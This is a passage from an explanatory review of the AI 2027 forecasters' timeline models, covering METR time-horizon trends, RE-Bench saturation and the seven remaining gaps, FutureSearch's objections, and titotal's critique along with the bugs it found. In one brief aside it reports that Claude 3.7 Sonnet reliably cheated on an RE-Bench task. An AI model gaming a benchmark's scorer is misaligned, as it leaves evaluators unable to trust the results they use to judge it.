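That seems plausible for people, but Lifland and Jurkovic noted in April 2025 that it might not carry over to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also thought doublings could get harder if each new horizon required a lot of practice on tasks of that length. The AI Futures Project's blog explains why such practice takes so much time. Playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, while a model can practise predicting the next word of a text billions of times.

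The other argument is based on where the trend must end. Suppose companies eventually build an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its time horizon would be infinite, because there would be no length at which it started to fail. If every doubling took the same amount of progress, the time horizon would still be finite after any finite amount of progress. So if such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, the doublings must get shorter at some point.

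Some people find an infinite horizon absurd, since there will always be problems too hard for any AI. But on METR's scale the AI only has to succeed at whatever people can do. Lifland illustrated this with human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. If their performance never varied, they would finish every task with time to spare. If luck played a part, they could make 100 attempts in the time allowed. With a 2% chance of success each time, and the ability to recognise a success, they would complete the task with a probability of

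$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

That is above 80% for tasks of any length, provided the 2% doesn't fall as tasks get longer. Lifland wasn't sure about this, but he expected a real superintelligence to resemble people sped up a million times, which would leave a much larger margin.

In April 2025 the forecasters had been less sure that infinite horizons would ever appear, because METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, gave the example of a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. If an AI can do such tasks 30% of the time, METR's method gives it a 50% horizon of under an hour, even though it is far better at them than people are. So an AI could surpass every human programmer and still have a finite horizon on this measure.

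Even if the argument is right, it leaves open when the curve will bend and how sharply, and a date in 2027 depends on both. Lifland's intuition was that doubling times would start to shrink substantially somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, he found that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. In the April 2025 model, doubling times shrink from the first doubling, at a horizon of 15 minutes. This shortens the time to reach Lifland's 10 work-years by 36 months, about 14 of which come before the AI reaches one work-month.

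The forecasters used a single value, 10%, rather than a range. At 5%, Lifland's horizon would take about 51 months to reach instead of 37, and at 15% about 28. They kept the same kind of curve in their December 2025 model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reported that changing this one setting in that model could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

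### Cost, speed and unreleased models

Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from two weeks to 30 months.

They based this estimate on how fast the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen. Epoch estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. A 30-fold fall takes about ten months at the median rate and about 18 months at 10-fold a year. Lifland also looked at faster trends and settled on a median of 6.9 months for an AI that started at human cost and speed. He then cut this by about half because the AIs in METR's tests were already perhaps five to ten times cheaper than people on average and roughly five times faster.

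Falling prices are an imperfect guide to speed. Lifland calculated that a 300-fold drop in price came with only about a 3.5-fold speedup. He expected a larger speedup for coding agents because they could learn to solve problems with less text, which saves time and money.

The last adjustment subtracts 1.2 months, with an interval from about a week to six months, because METR tested models that were already public, while the milestone concerns what a company has internally.

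### Help from AI along the way

Adding these months to Lifland's middle values and counting from March 2025 gives July 2028 if doubling times shrink and July 2031 if they stay constant. Both dates are well after the model's published median for him, August 2027, because the model also includes AI speeding up the research that produces better AI before the superhuman coder arrives.

Lifland's progress multiplier starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code raised it smoothly between the two. After a fraction *f* of the journey, it was

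$$m = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{f}$$

which is about 3 at the halfway point. Lifland had intended a slower rise, and the forecasters later corrected the error. Computing power, the other half of progress, keeps growing at its old speed. The overall pace is therefore the average of *m* and 1, or about twice normal at the halfway point and nearly five times normal at the end. Over the whole journey this cuts the time to a little over half for Lifland. It cuts Jurkovic's to about 60%, because his multiplier reaches only 5.5.

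| | Lifland, constant doublings | Lifland, shrinking doublings | Jurkovic, constant doublings | Jurkovic, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to reach the required horizon | 73 | 37 | 45 | 29 |
| With 4 months for cost and speed | 77 | 41 | 49 | 33 |
| With AI's help along the way | 40 | 21 | 29 | 20 |
| Less 1.2 months for unreleased models | 39 | 20 | 28 | 19 |
| Approximate date | June 2028 | November 2026 | July 2027 | October 2026 |
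| Date without AI's help | July 2031 | July 2028 | February 2029 | November 2027 |

The dates are approximate because they come from hand calculations with the middle values. But without AI's help, none of the four cases reaches the milestone by March 2027, the story's date. The earliest case, which combines Jurkovic's short horizon with shrinking doubling times, reaches it in November 2027.

### The published dates

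In April 2025, the simulation with Lifland's settings gave a median date of August 2027 for the superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. With Jurkovic's settings, the median was also 2027, and the interval ran from 2025 to 2033. Lifland's settings gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the most likely single year was 2026. His median falls between the hand-calculated dates for shrinking and constant doubling times, as expected, because he gave the two equal weight.

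The lower end of Lifland's interval corresponds to a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within about six months of publication. Such an early arrival requires several favourable values at once, such as a short required horizon and doubling times that are already short and keep shrinking. The long tail of late dates comes mostly from doubling times that stay constant or lengthen, combined with a very long required horizon.

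Kwa and colleagues had also estimated, with a simpler calculation, that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 if the faster trend since 2024 continued. The AI Futures Project called the match "kind of a coincidence". The superhuman coder is a harder target, and the model predicts it for the same year only because it gives more weight to superexponential growth.

Lifland put significantly more weight on the forecasters' other method. Extending the trend uses a single number, the required horizon, to account for every difference between METR's tasks and the work of an AI company. He thought it more useful to estimate those differences one by one.

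## The second dating method: a saturated benchmark plus the remaining gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive in two steps. They first estimated when an AI would match the best human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. Then they listed seven ways work at an AI company is harder than those problems, and estimated how many months of progress it would take to overcome each. FutureSearch's forecasters followed the same steps with their own numbers.

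### The tasks in RE-Bench

RE-Bench has seven tasks, including speeding up a training script and teaching a small language model to answer questions. On nearly all of them, a program scores the solution whenever the person or AI asks. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues report 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Of those attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% scored at least 1, the score of a strong reference solution.

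Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the tasks. They dropped one because an AI that keeps the best of many attempts could do well on it by luck. They dropped another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR hadn't found instructions that stopped the cheating. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI at the time, scored about 0.6 when it could keep its best attempt.

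A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it has little left to measure. The forecasters set that point at a score of 1.5. The benchmark's designers had estimated the highest achievable score on each task, and those estimates averaged 1.67, including the two tasks the forecasters dropped. The forecasters chose a slightly lower figure to be sure an AI could reach it.

A score of 1.5 beats about 95% of the human attempts. The forecasters thought the single best engineer would average roughly that score across the tasks, since a top-5% result on one task partly reflects luck. The AI couldn't cost more than a person doing the same work, but it could keep the best of many attempts, because the human experts could also check their scores as they went.

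### The curve that reached 1.5 in 2026

Scores on a benchmark often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic fit a logistic curve, which has this shape, to the record scores over time:

$$s(t) = \frac{U}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *U* is the ceiling, *k* sets how steep the curve is and *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. The forecasters didn't know the ceiling, so they assumed it was about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With a ceiling of 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 30% of the way up, and an AI scoring 1.5 would be 75% of the way up. The curve reaches 1.5 in 2026.

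Changing the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the date by about half a year, and a higher ceiling makes it earlier because the curve is still steep when it passes 1.5. Critics later criticized the fit, and the forecasters thought it slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Lifland and FutureSearch gave saturation an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Measured in months from April 2025, the geometric midpoints of these ranges fall around October 2026 and December 2025, respectively.

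Later scores suggest that 2026 was a reasonable guess. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in February 2026, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. That is slightly above the 90th percentile of the human attempts but still short of 1.5. On one task, the model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

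Google's average isn't quite comparable to the forecasters' threshold because the tasks and time limits differ. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company leaves out two tasks that need internet access and keeps both tasks that the forecasters dropped, so the two sets share only three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro also had 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, while the forecasters' curve allowed 16 hours.

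Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page that compiles METR's published test logs, gives pass rates instead of averages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3% of the time, GPT-5 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. But METR sets the pass mark at the average human score, far below the forecasters' threshold of 1.5, so Opus 4.6's pass rate doesn't establish that it matches the best engineer. Companies have released stronger models since February, and an AI may well have reached 1.5, but neither the averages nor the pass rates are enough to confirm it.

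### Seven gaps

The forecasters measured each remaining gap in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. Each milestone adds a requirement to those of the one before it, so an AI has to pass them in order and the gap lengths can be added up. The table gives each forecaster's median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must do to cross it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
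| Time horizon | Finish projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 [2–144] | 16 [1–125] | 12.7 [1.7–48] |
| Engineering complexity | Do the same in a codebase of more than 500,000 lines | 3 [0.5–18] | 3 [0.5–18] | 11 [2.4–33.9] |
| Feedback loops | Do the same without tests, from a vague description | 6 [0.8–45] | 3 [0.5–18] | 18.3 [1.7–58] |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 [0.5–4] | 1.2 [0.5–3] | 2 [0.7–5.3] |
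| Specialization | Work on the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 [0.5–6] | 0.4 [0.1–2] | 2.4 [0.5–4.7] |
| Cost and speed | Do it with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 [1–48] | 6 [1–36] | 13.5 [4.5–36] |
| Unknowns | Meet the full definition of a superhuman coder | 5.5 [1–30] | 3 [0.5–18] | 14.7 [2–58.8] |
| **Sum of the medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

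To close the time horizon gap, the AI must succeed at 80% of month-long projects, at human cost and speed, while changing up to 10,000 lines of code. Lifland guessed that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would match top experts on 60% of eight-hour tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. The median estimate of the required horizon is about 90 hours, so the AI needs roughly five doublings, which would take about 15 months at the median doubling time of three months. The simulation also lets the doublings speed up or slow down, and it gives 18 months for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic.

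The 90 hours are far below the 10 work-years that Lifland required in the first method. The second method compares the AI with top experts instead of METR's testers, and its other six gaps cover most of what the longer horizon had to account for.

**Engineering complexity.** The AI now has to change more than 20,000 lines of code, in files that total more than 500,000 lines. Lifland treated this as two more doublings in the size of the task. At three months per doubling, that would take six months, but he halved the estimate to three because nothing else about the task was getting harder.

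**Feedback loops.** An engineer on a real project often has no scoring program and only a rough idea of what the result should be. Lifland started from RE-Bench, where an AI scores higher if it can make several attempts and keep the best one. He guessed that losing this advantage would set an AI back 1 to 18 months. That loss might be only 5% to 50% of the full difficulty of working with poor feedback, so he scaled it up. He then cut the result by 50–90% because an AI that could handle month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback.

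He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months. The write-up mistakenly multiplies by 2 to 10, although 5% implies a factor of 20. Using 20 gives a median of 6 months and an interval that matches his.

Jurkovic's median of 3 months is harder to reconcile with his own evidence. He estimated the whole gap at 12 to 24 months and expected half of it to be closed already, which leaves 6 to 12. He also found that, on tasks longer than an hour, AI reached its best result on METR's messier tasks about seven months after it reached the same result on the tidy ones. On shorter tasks, the delay was 15 months. He chose a lower median because he thought training on easily graded tasks might carry over well to the rest.

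All the forecasters thought the gaps for parallel projects and specialization were small. An AI that can work in a 500,000-line codebase without tests probably has most of the skills it needs to connect a training pipeline to a data-analysis pipeline. Jurkovic thought companies could adapt a model to their internal projects fairly easily, and that models would probably be best at AI engineering anyway.

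**Cost and speed.** For this gap, the AI is assumed to start out costing as much as a person and working at the same pace. Jurkovic thought the first capable AI might need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, and his examples suggested that prices fell about tenfold a year. Together those figures imply one to two years, but his median estimate is six months. He allowed that companies might never let their models get expensive.

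**Unknowns.** The last gap covers whatever the forecasters had missed, so its only milestone is the superhuman coder itself.

The forecasters noted that the other milestones were measurable in principle, but that nobody had yet built a benchmark for them. So in 2025 nobody could check whether three or eleven months was the better estimate for large codebases.

### Why the medians don't add up to the median

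Adding up the medians shows how the forecasters differ, but the total isn't the model's median. Suppose two gaps each take 1, 3 or 10 months, with equal chances. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. The nine equally likely combinations total 2, 4, 4, 6, 11, 11, 13, 13 and 20 months. The median total is 11, because one long gap is enough to make the total long.

The effect is strong here because the ranges are lopsided. Lifland's estimate of the feedback gap has a median of 6 months, but its average is about 20 months on the lognormal curve he assumed.

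The simulation also assumes that the gaps tend to be long or short together, with a correlation of 0.7. This is sensible because an AI that struggles with large codebases will probably struggle with vague instructions too. In the example, if both gaps were always long or short together, the only possible totals would be 2, 6 and 20, and the median would be 6 again. Correlation therefore brings the median total closer to the sum of the medians, but it also makes very short and very long totals more likely. At 0.7, the median total should still be longer than the 42.5 months in Lifland's column.

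### From months of progress to a date

If progress stayed at its 2024 pace, 42.5 months starting in October 2026 would end in spring 2030. The simulation gives an earlier date because it assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. The forecasters expected algorithmic progress to be 5–60% faster than in 2024 when an AI saturates RE-Bench. They pictured agents that could sometimes do hours of work alone but still needed a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks. Such agents might make many researchers 50% more productive, but algorithmic progress would speed up by perhaps 15% because researchers would have to wait for computing power.

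*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, a saturated test of reproducing published research, and reported that the work went about twice as fast with AI as when people did it alone. The true speedup is probably larger, because a fifth of the human-only attempts ran out of time. The forecasters' estimate of a 50% speedup is lower, but it is for all of a researcher's work, while CORE-Bench covers a single well-defined kind of task.

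From that modest start, the progress multiplier rises to the same levels as in the first method, and the same bug makes it rise too fast. In a hand calculation with the middle values, Lifland's 42.5 months shrink to about 22 and Jurkovic's 32.6 to about 19. That puts the milestone around August 2028 for Lifland and July 2027 for Jurkovic, or about a month earlier inside the companies.

The model also assumes slower progress in 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that by then companies would struggle to keep raising their spending on training, so they halved the growth of computing power. They also halved the pace of human-driven research because they expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

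To combine this with AI's help, they took the geometric mean of two extreme cases. For example, if algorithmic progress is running at three times the 2024 rate and AI multiplies what people do, halving the human part cuts the pace to 1.5 times the 2024 rate. If AI instead adds its own work to theirs, the pace falls only to 2.5 times. The geometric mean is about 1.9.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
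|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2027 | January 2032 |
| 80% interval | December 2025 to after 2050 | 2025 to 2044 | 2026 to after 2050 |

The slowdown affects the three forecasts differently. About half of Lifland's simulated runs finish before 2029, so the slowdown barely changes his median and mostly stretches the later half of his forecast. FutureSearch's median comes three years after the slowdown begins, so the slowdown delays that median too.

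Lifland's median with this method is 16 months later than the August 2027 he got by extending METR's trend in task length. His most likely single year is 2027, a year later than in the other method. Agreement between the two methods is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the largest gap in this method is estimated by extending the same trend.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

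FutureSearch's estimate for the time horizon gap, 12.7 months, was slightly shorter than the others'. Its disagreement is almost entirely about what the trend leaves out, with feedback loops and unknowns accounting for two-thirds of the difference between its total and Lifland's.

Dan Schwarz, one of FutureSearch's forecasters, called feedback loops "our biggest crux" in a post on LessWrong. Companies train AIs on feedback from people, from models that imitate those people, or from automatic tests. Schwarz argued that if a software task takes a person six months, it's hard to see how building an AI that can do it could take much less than six months, since people might need that long to produce training examples or check the results.

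FutureSearch also pointed out that AIs relied heavily on RE-Bench's scoring program. The AIs checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3.4 times for human experts, and a substantial part of their performance came from adjusting the starting settings until the score went up. An AI that works this way loses much of its advantage without feedback on its progress.

Lifland replied to this kind of worry that a month-long project contains many smaller decisions that no test checks, so an AI that can finish such a project has already learned to work with little feedback. He added that once an AI can do long tasks that are easy to check, generalizing to vaguer ones doesn't seem much harder. Schwarz's six-month argument is strong if long projects need skills that short ones don't teach, but weak if Lifland is right, because the AI could then learn from shorter tasks and companies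 wouldn't need many six-month examples.

Lifland wasn't confident in his position. He admitted that progress on tidy benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him and that its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. That is a reason to expect a long gap, and Schwarz quoted the admission to support his own view.

On engineering complexity, Lifland and FutureSearch disagreed about whether large code changes are just bigger versions of small ones. Lifland extrapolated from the growth in lines of code. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task from a small change, and that an AI might need artificial training examples that would be very hard to make. On cost, Schwarz expected prices to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland relied on Epoch's median of fiftyfold.

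Schwarz's main candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents. Even if a person chooses the project, the agents still have to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. This seems a reasonable concern for a milestone that requires thousands of agents. But *Timelines Forecast* gives the same explanation from FutureSearch under both feedback loops and unknowns, so its two longest non-trend gaps may partly count the same difficulty.

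FutureSearch had other reasons for caution that don't fit any of the seven gaps. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) argued that real experiments can take weeks or months, that companies might care more about selling products than automating their own research, and that a longer wait would give governments more time to intervene. Partly for such reasons, the group's unpublished final forecast had a median of November 2033, later than its model's.

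### FutureSearch's review after six months

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued on a podcast that coding agents would take far longer to work well than *AI 2027* implied. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch responded to the interview by checking its own reasons for expecting a slower pace.

FutureSearch reviewed the leading companies and found Anthropic strongly focused on using coding agents to speed up its own research, while OpenAI had moved toward consumer products such as a video app and shopping features. It saw no change at Google DeepMind and little sign that xAI or Meta were trying to automate their research. It reasoned that if Anthropic was the only company on the path the scenario describes, the scenario was less likely, because Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons.

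FutureSearch called this "light" evidence for its view, which seems right. A company's priorities affect how much it spends on automating research, but we can learn little from them about how hard it is for an AI to work without feedback or in a huge codebase. The review also treated the fact that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had all moved their dates later since April as light evidence. That was a change in other people's judgement, and it partly reversed within six months. In April 2026, Schwarz moved his own date from 2032 to 2031. He still thought the obstacles FutureSearch had predicted were real, but he was less sure they would slow development very much.

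## Errors found in the 2025 models and what correcting them did

Lifland made the first corrections five weeks after the scenario appeared. In a 7 May 2025 appendix to the timelines forecast, he revised both dating methods, which moved their median dates for a superhuman coder 18 and 15 months later. A reader named Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired every change, and the AI Futures Project paid him $500 under its offer of rewards for useful criticism.

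| Version | Median date | 80% interval | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in task length, April 2025 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 | 2026 |
| Extending the trend in task length, May 2025 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 | 2027 |
| RE-Bench and the remaining gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 | 2027 |
| RE-Bench and the remaining gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

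All of these dates use Lifland's settings. His co-authors didn't necessarily endorse the update, and neither did Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change on the median, in months:

| Change | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| A chance of superexponential growth that rises with the time horizon | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
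| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast for growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast the doublings shrink | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum** | **+21** | **+13** |
| **Actual change in the median** | **+18** | **+15** |

The sums don't match the actual changes because each figure comes from 5,000 simulated runs and can be off by a month or two.

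In the April model, if AI makes research on algorithms five times as productive, algorithms improve five times as fast for as long as that help lasts. In the May model, AI multiplies research effort instead, and each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same amount of progress. Tom Davidson's takeoff model makes the same assumption.

If a field has done 100 units of research and adds 50, 75 and 112.5 units over the next three years, its total grows by half each year and progress is steady. If AI multiplies the yearly effort by five, the total instead rises to 350, then 725, then about 1,290. Measured in doublings of the total, progress is 3.1 times as fast as without AI in the first year, 1.8 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third. The April model would have made it five times as fast in all three years.

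The second change made doubling times shrink from the first doubling in 25% of Lifland's runs, instead of 45% as in April. In the May version, the chance that they would start shrinking later rose with the time horizon, because Lifland thought the arguments for shrinking were stronger for long tasks. This delayed the date predicted by the first method, which starts at 15 minutes, but hardly affected the date from the second, which starts extending the trend at a few hours.

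### Titotal's critique and the curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, mostly of the April version. Titotal rewrote its formulas from the code and plotted them. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger thezvi, called the critique a "high-effort, highly detailed, real engagement". Lifland and Kokotajlo answered briefly at the time and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Their group published its full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

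Titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, which the forecast described in words, without an equation. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, one can solve for the number of doublings after *t* months and get the time horizon:

$$H(t) = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. Before any help from AI, the curve gives these horizons:

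| Months after the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours |
| 36 | 5 work-years |
| 42 | 6,800 work-years |
| 45 | infinite |

After 45 months the bracket is negative and the formula gives complex numbers, as titotal found when calculating the horizon for 2030. Titotal accepted that a formula can be a good approximation for a few years and break down later, but wanted strong evidence for such an unusual curve and found none. Titotal also doubted that longer tasks get relatively easier for language models, because far more tutorials and worked examples exist for one-week jobs than for one-year jobs.

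The forecasters defended the curve. They pointed out that METR's own paper had also predicted an infinite horizon for an AI that can do everything expert humans can, and they described three ways in which success might depend on task length for an AI that plans better than people do:

- Success rises with length, because a longer task also gives the AI more time and computing power.
- Success falls with length but levels off above 80%.
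- Success eventually drops below 80%, but only for extremely long tasks.

Only the third leaves the AI with a finite 80% horizon, and the forecasters thought the other two were substantially more likely.

This is a reasonable case that the curve must bend at some point, but it doesn't support the figure of 10%. Lifland's estimates of the difficulty of different doublings implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last when comparing hours with weeks, but 30% easier when comparing weeks with years.

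Past measurements can't show which curve is right either. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that point. The forecasters agreed that many different lines fit the data and wrote that this part of the critique would have suited their own blog.

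Their other argument is that long projects mostly repeat the same planning skills. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reply objected that a loop of trying, failing and revising also describes a bacterial colony developing resistance to antibiotics. Long tasks might require abilities that such a loop doesn't capture, and doublings could then get harder at some unknown length.

People who reject the curve can still use the rest of the model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an earlier run of the code with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero. Lifland said this setting still left a more than 10% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027.

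### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

On this curve, the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and how fast later doubling times shrink, not on the AI's present ability. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which would add more than 13 years if each took 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, they add only eight months to the time needed to reach Lifland's horizon of 10 work-years.

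The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. In their view, the difficulty of a doubling depends on the AI's ability, so the doubling that starts at 15 minutes should take 4.5 months whenever it happens, and earlier ones should take longer. An AI with a horizon of about one minute is four doublings short of 15 minutes. Those doublings would take 6.9, 6.2, 5.6 and 5 months, which delays the milestone by almost two years. Changing only the starting horizon delays it by less than three months.

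This answers the nanosecond example, since nobody should expect a far weaker AI to improve at the same rate. But the shape of the curve and the doubling time still largely determine the date, and both are harder to measure than the horizon of an existing model. Titotal had also asked for uncertainty in the starting horizon. The forecasters thought that was plausible but wouldn't change the result much, which is correct given their curve.

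### The model run backward

A model of steady improvement should roughly reproduce the past when run backwards. When titotal tried this with Jurkovic's middle values, the superexponential curve fitted METR's measurements of older AIs badly. The progress multiplier also fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. But Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants were making algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

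The main cause was a bug. Lifland meant only the extra speed from AI to grow at a steady percentage rate, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. He thought that going from a 10% speedup to 20% was about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The code applied the steady growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through, the code and the intended method give

$$1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{0.5} = 3.06 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{0.5} = 1.87$$

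The two versions agree at the start and the end but nowhere else:

| Share of the journey completed | Multiplier in the code | Multiplier Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| Half a journey before the start | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

With computing power still growing at its old speed, the overall pace at the halfway point should have been 1.4 times normal instead of twice normal. In the hand calculation for Lifland's middle values, the 77 months needed with constant doubling times fall to 50 instead of 40, and the 41 months needed with shrinking doubling times fall to 27 instead of 21. The forecasters found that fixing the bug in the full simulation moved the first method's median about nine months later.

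The forecasters then ran the corrected model backward. Its multipliers roughly matched past values estimated by six people, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic. This is weak support, because nobody has measured those values and most of the six worked with the group. The superexponential curve now fitted METR's data much better, although the version with constant doubling times fitted the three earliest AI models worse. The forecasters admitted that the good fit was partly luck, as they hadn't run the model backward before publishing it. The correction moved the predicted date later, but it also removed titotal's best evidence against the superexponential curve, which makes the date early.

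The forecasters did not want to give past data too much weight. METR had measured the earliest models on a different set of tasks, and the forecasters thought GPT-3's time horizon should be about zero rather than two seconds.

The AI 2027 forecasters became less sure of the 4.5-month doubling time, which titotal suspected was due to a temporary speedup. By early December 2025, they had raised their median to between 5.5 and 6 months. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That result was consistent with either a faster or a slower trend, because the doubling time was about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February but about four counting from the forecast's publication in April. The simulation counted from April, so it treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as new when it was already more than a month old.

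### RE-Bench and the time-horizon trend

titotal objected to the second method's assumption that RE-Bench scores would level off at about 2. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores were already near their maximum and would never reach the required 1.5. The forecasters had said that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, scores in the model would never reach 1.5, so the milestone would never arrive.

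The forecasters answered that estimating the ceiling was better than letting a few early scores determine it. They were right, because METR's reference solutions score 1 and some people had scored higher, so a ceiling near the 0.6 that AIs had reached can't be correct. But the date from the fit then depends heavily on a human estimate, and the simulation didn't use the fit's output anyway. It used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Titotal first wrote that the forecast had left this out, then withdrew the claim after the forecasters pointed to the table that listed the dates. The forecasters later added that the dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve.

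Titotal also asked why the method needed RE-Bench at all. The forecasters guessed when an AI would saturate the benchmark, what the AI's time horizon would be by then and how fast that horizon would be doubling. They could have extended METR's trend from the present instead.

The guesses don't fit the trend well. Lifland's middle values give an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours in October 2026, doubling every three months. At that constant rate, the horizon 18 months earlier, in April 2025, would have been about two minutes, but the best model's was 15 minutes. The shorter doubling time also applied to the runs with exponential growth, where by definition it should have stayed at 4.5 months.

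The forecasters explained part of the mismatch by noting that the second method compares AIs with top experts, so its horizons might be five times as long on METR's scale. That would turn the two minutes into about 12 and nearly close the gap in 2025. But a three-month doubling time is more than twice as fast as the long-run trend, so the curve is still far off for older models.

They conceded the larger point, saying they "basically agree" that the RE-Bench step had no purpose, and blamed much of the problem on a lack of time. They left the step out of their next model. They also conceded that Lifland's estimate for large codebases might be inconsistent with superexponential growth. He had assumed three months per doubling, but if each doubling took less time than the last, doublings would take less than two months by then. Correcting this would move the date earlier by only about a month.

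### The graph on the website

The scenario's website had a graph showing METR's measurements next to a curve that rose to a time horizon of years by March 2027. The simulation did not produce this curve, though readers could easily assume it had. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI models.

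The forecasters said the curve was a simplified picture of the path in the story. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run but ran out of time. While preparing their reply, they found another bug, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. They also compared the graph with the simulated runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. The published curve was at the edge of that group because it rose unusually fast in 2025, while the curve they had intended to draw was well within it.

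The AI 2027 team apologised and published a new version of the graph that includes real model runs, but thought titotal had exaggerated the problem. Titotal was concerned that people were using the original curve, which the forecasting model hadn't produced, to judge the forecast. When OpenAI released new models in April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote that their time horizons matched the faster growth the group had predicted. Kokotajlo called them consistent with the superexponential prediction, though he said it was "way too early to call". Both were comparing the new models with the original curve.

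The forecasters replied that the mistake had weakened their own case, since the model's typical run had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph showed, and the new models would have looked further ahead of it. They were right, but this shows only that AIs were improving quickly that spring. The forecasters agreed that it was minor evidence and did little to show whether doubling times were shrinking. Correcting the graph changed no predicted dates because it wasn't an input to the simulation.

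### Two other mistakes admitted in December

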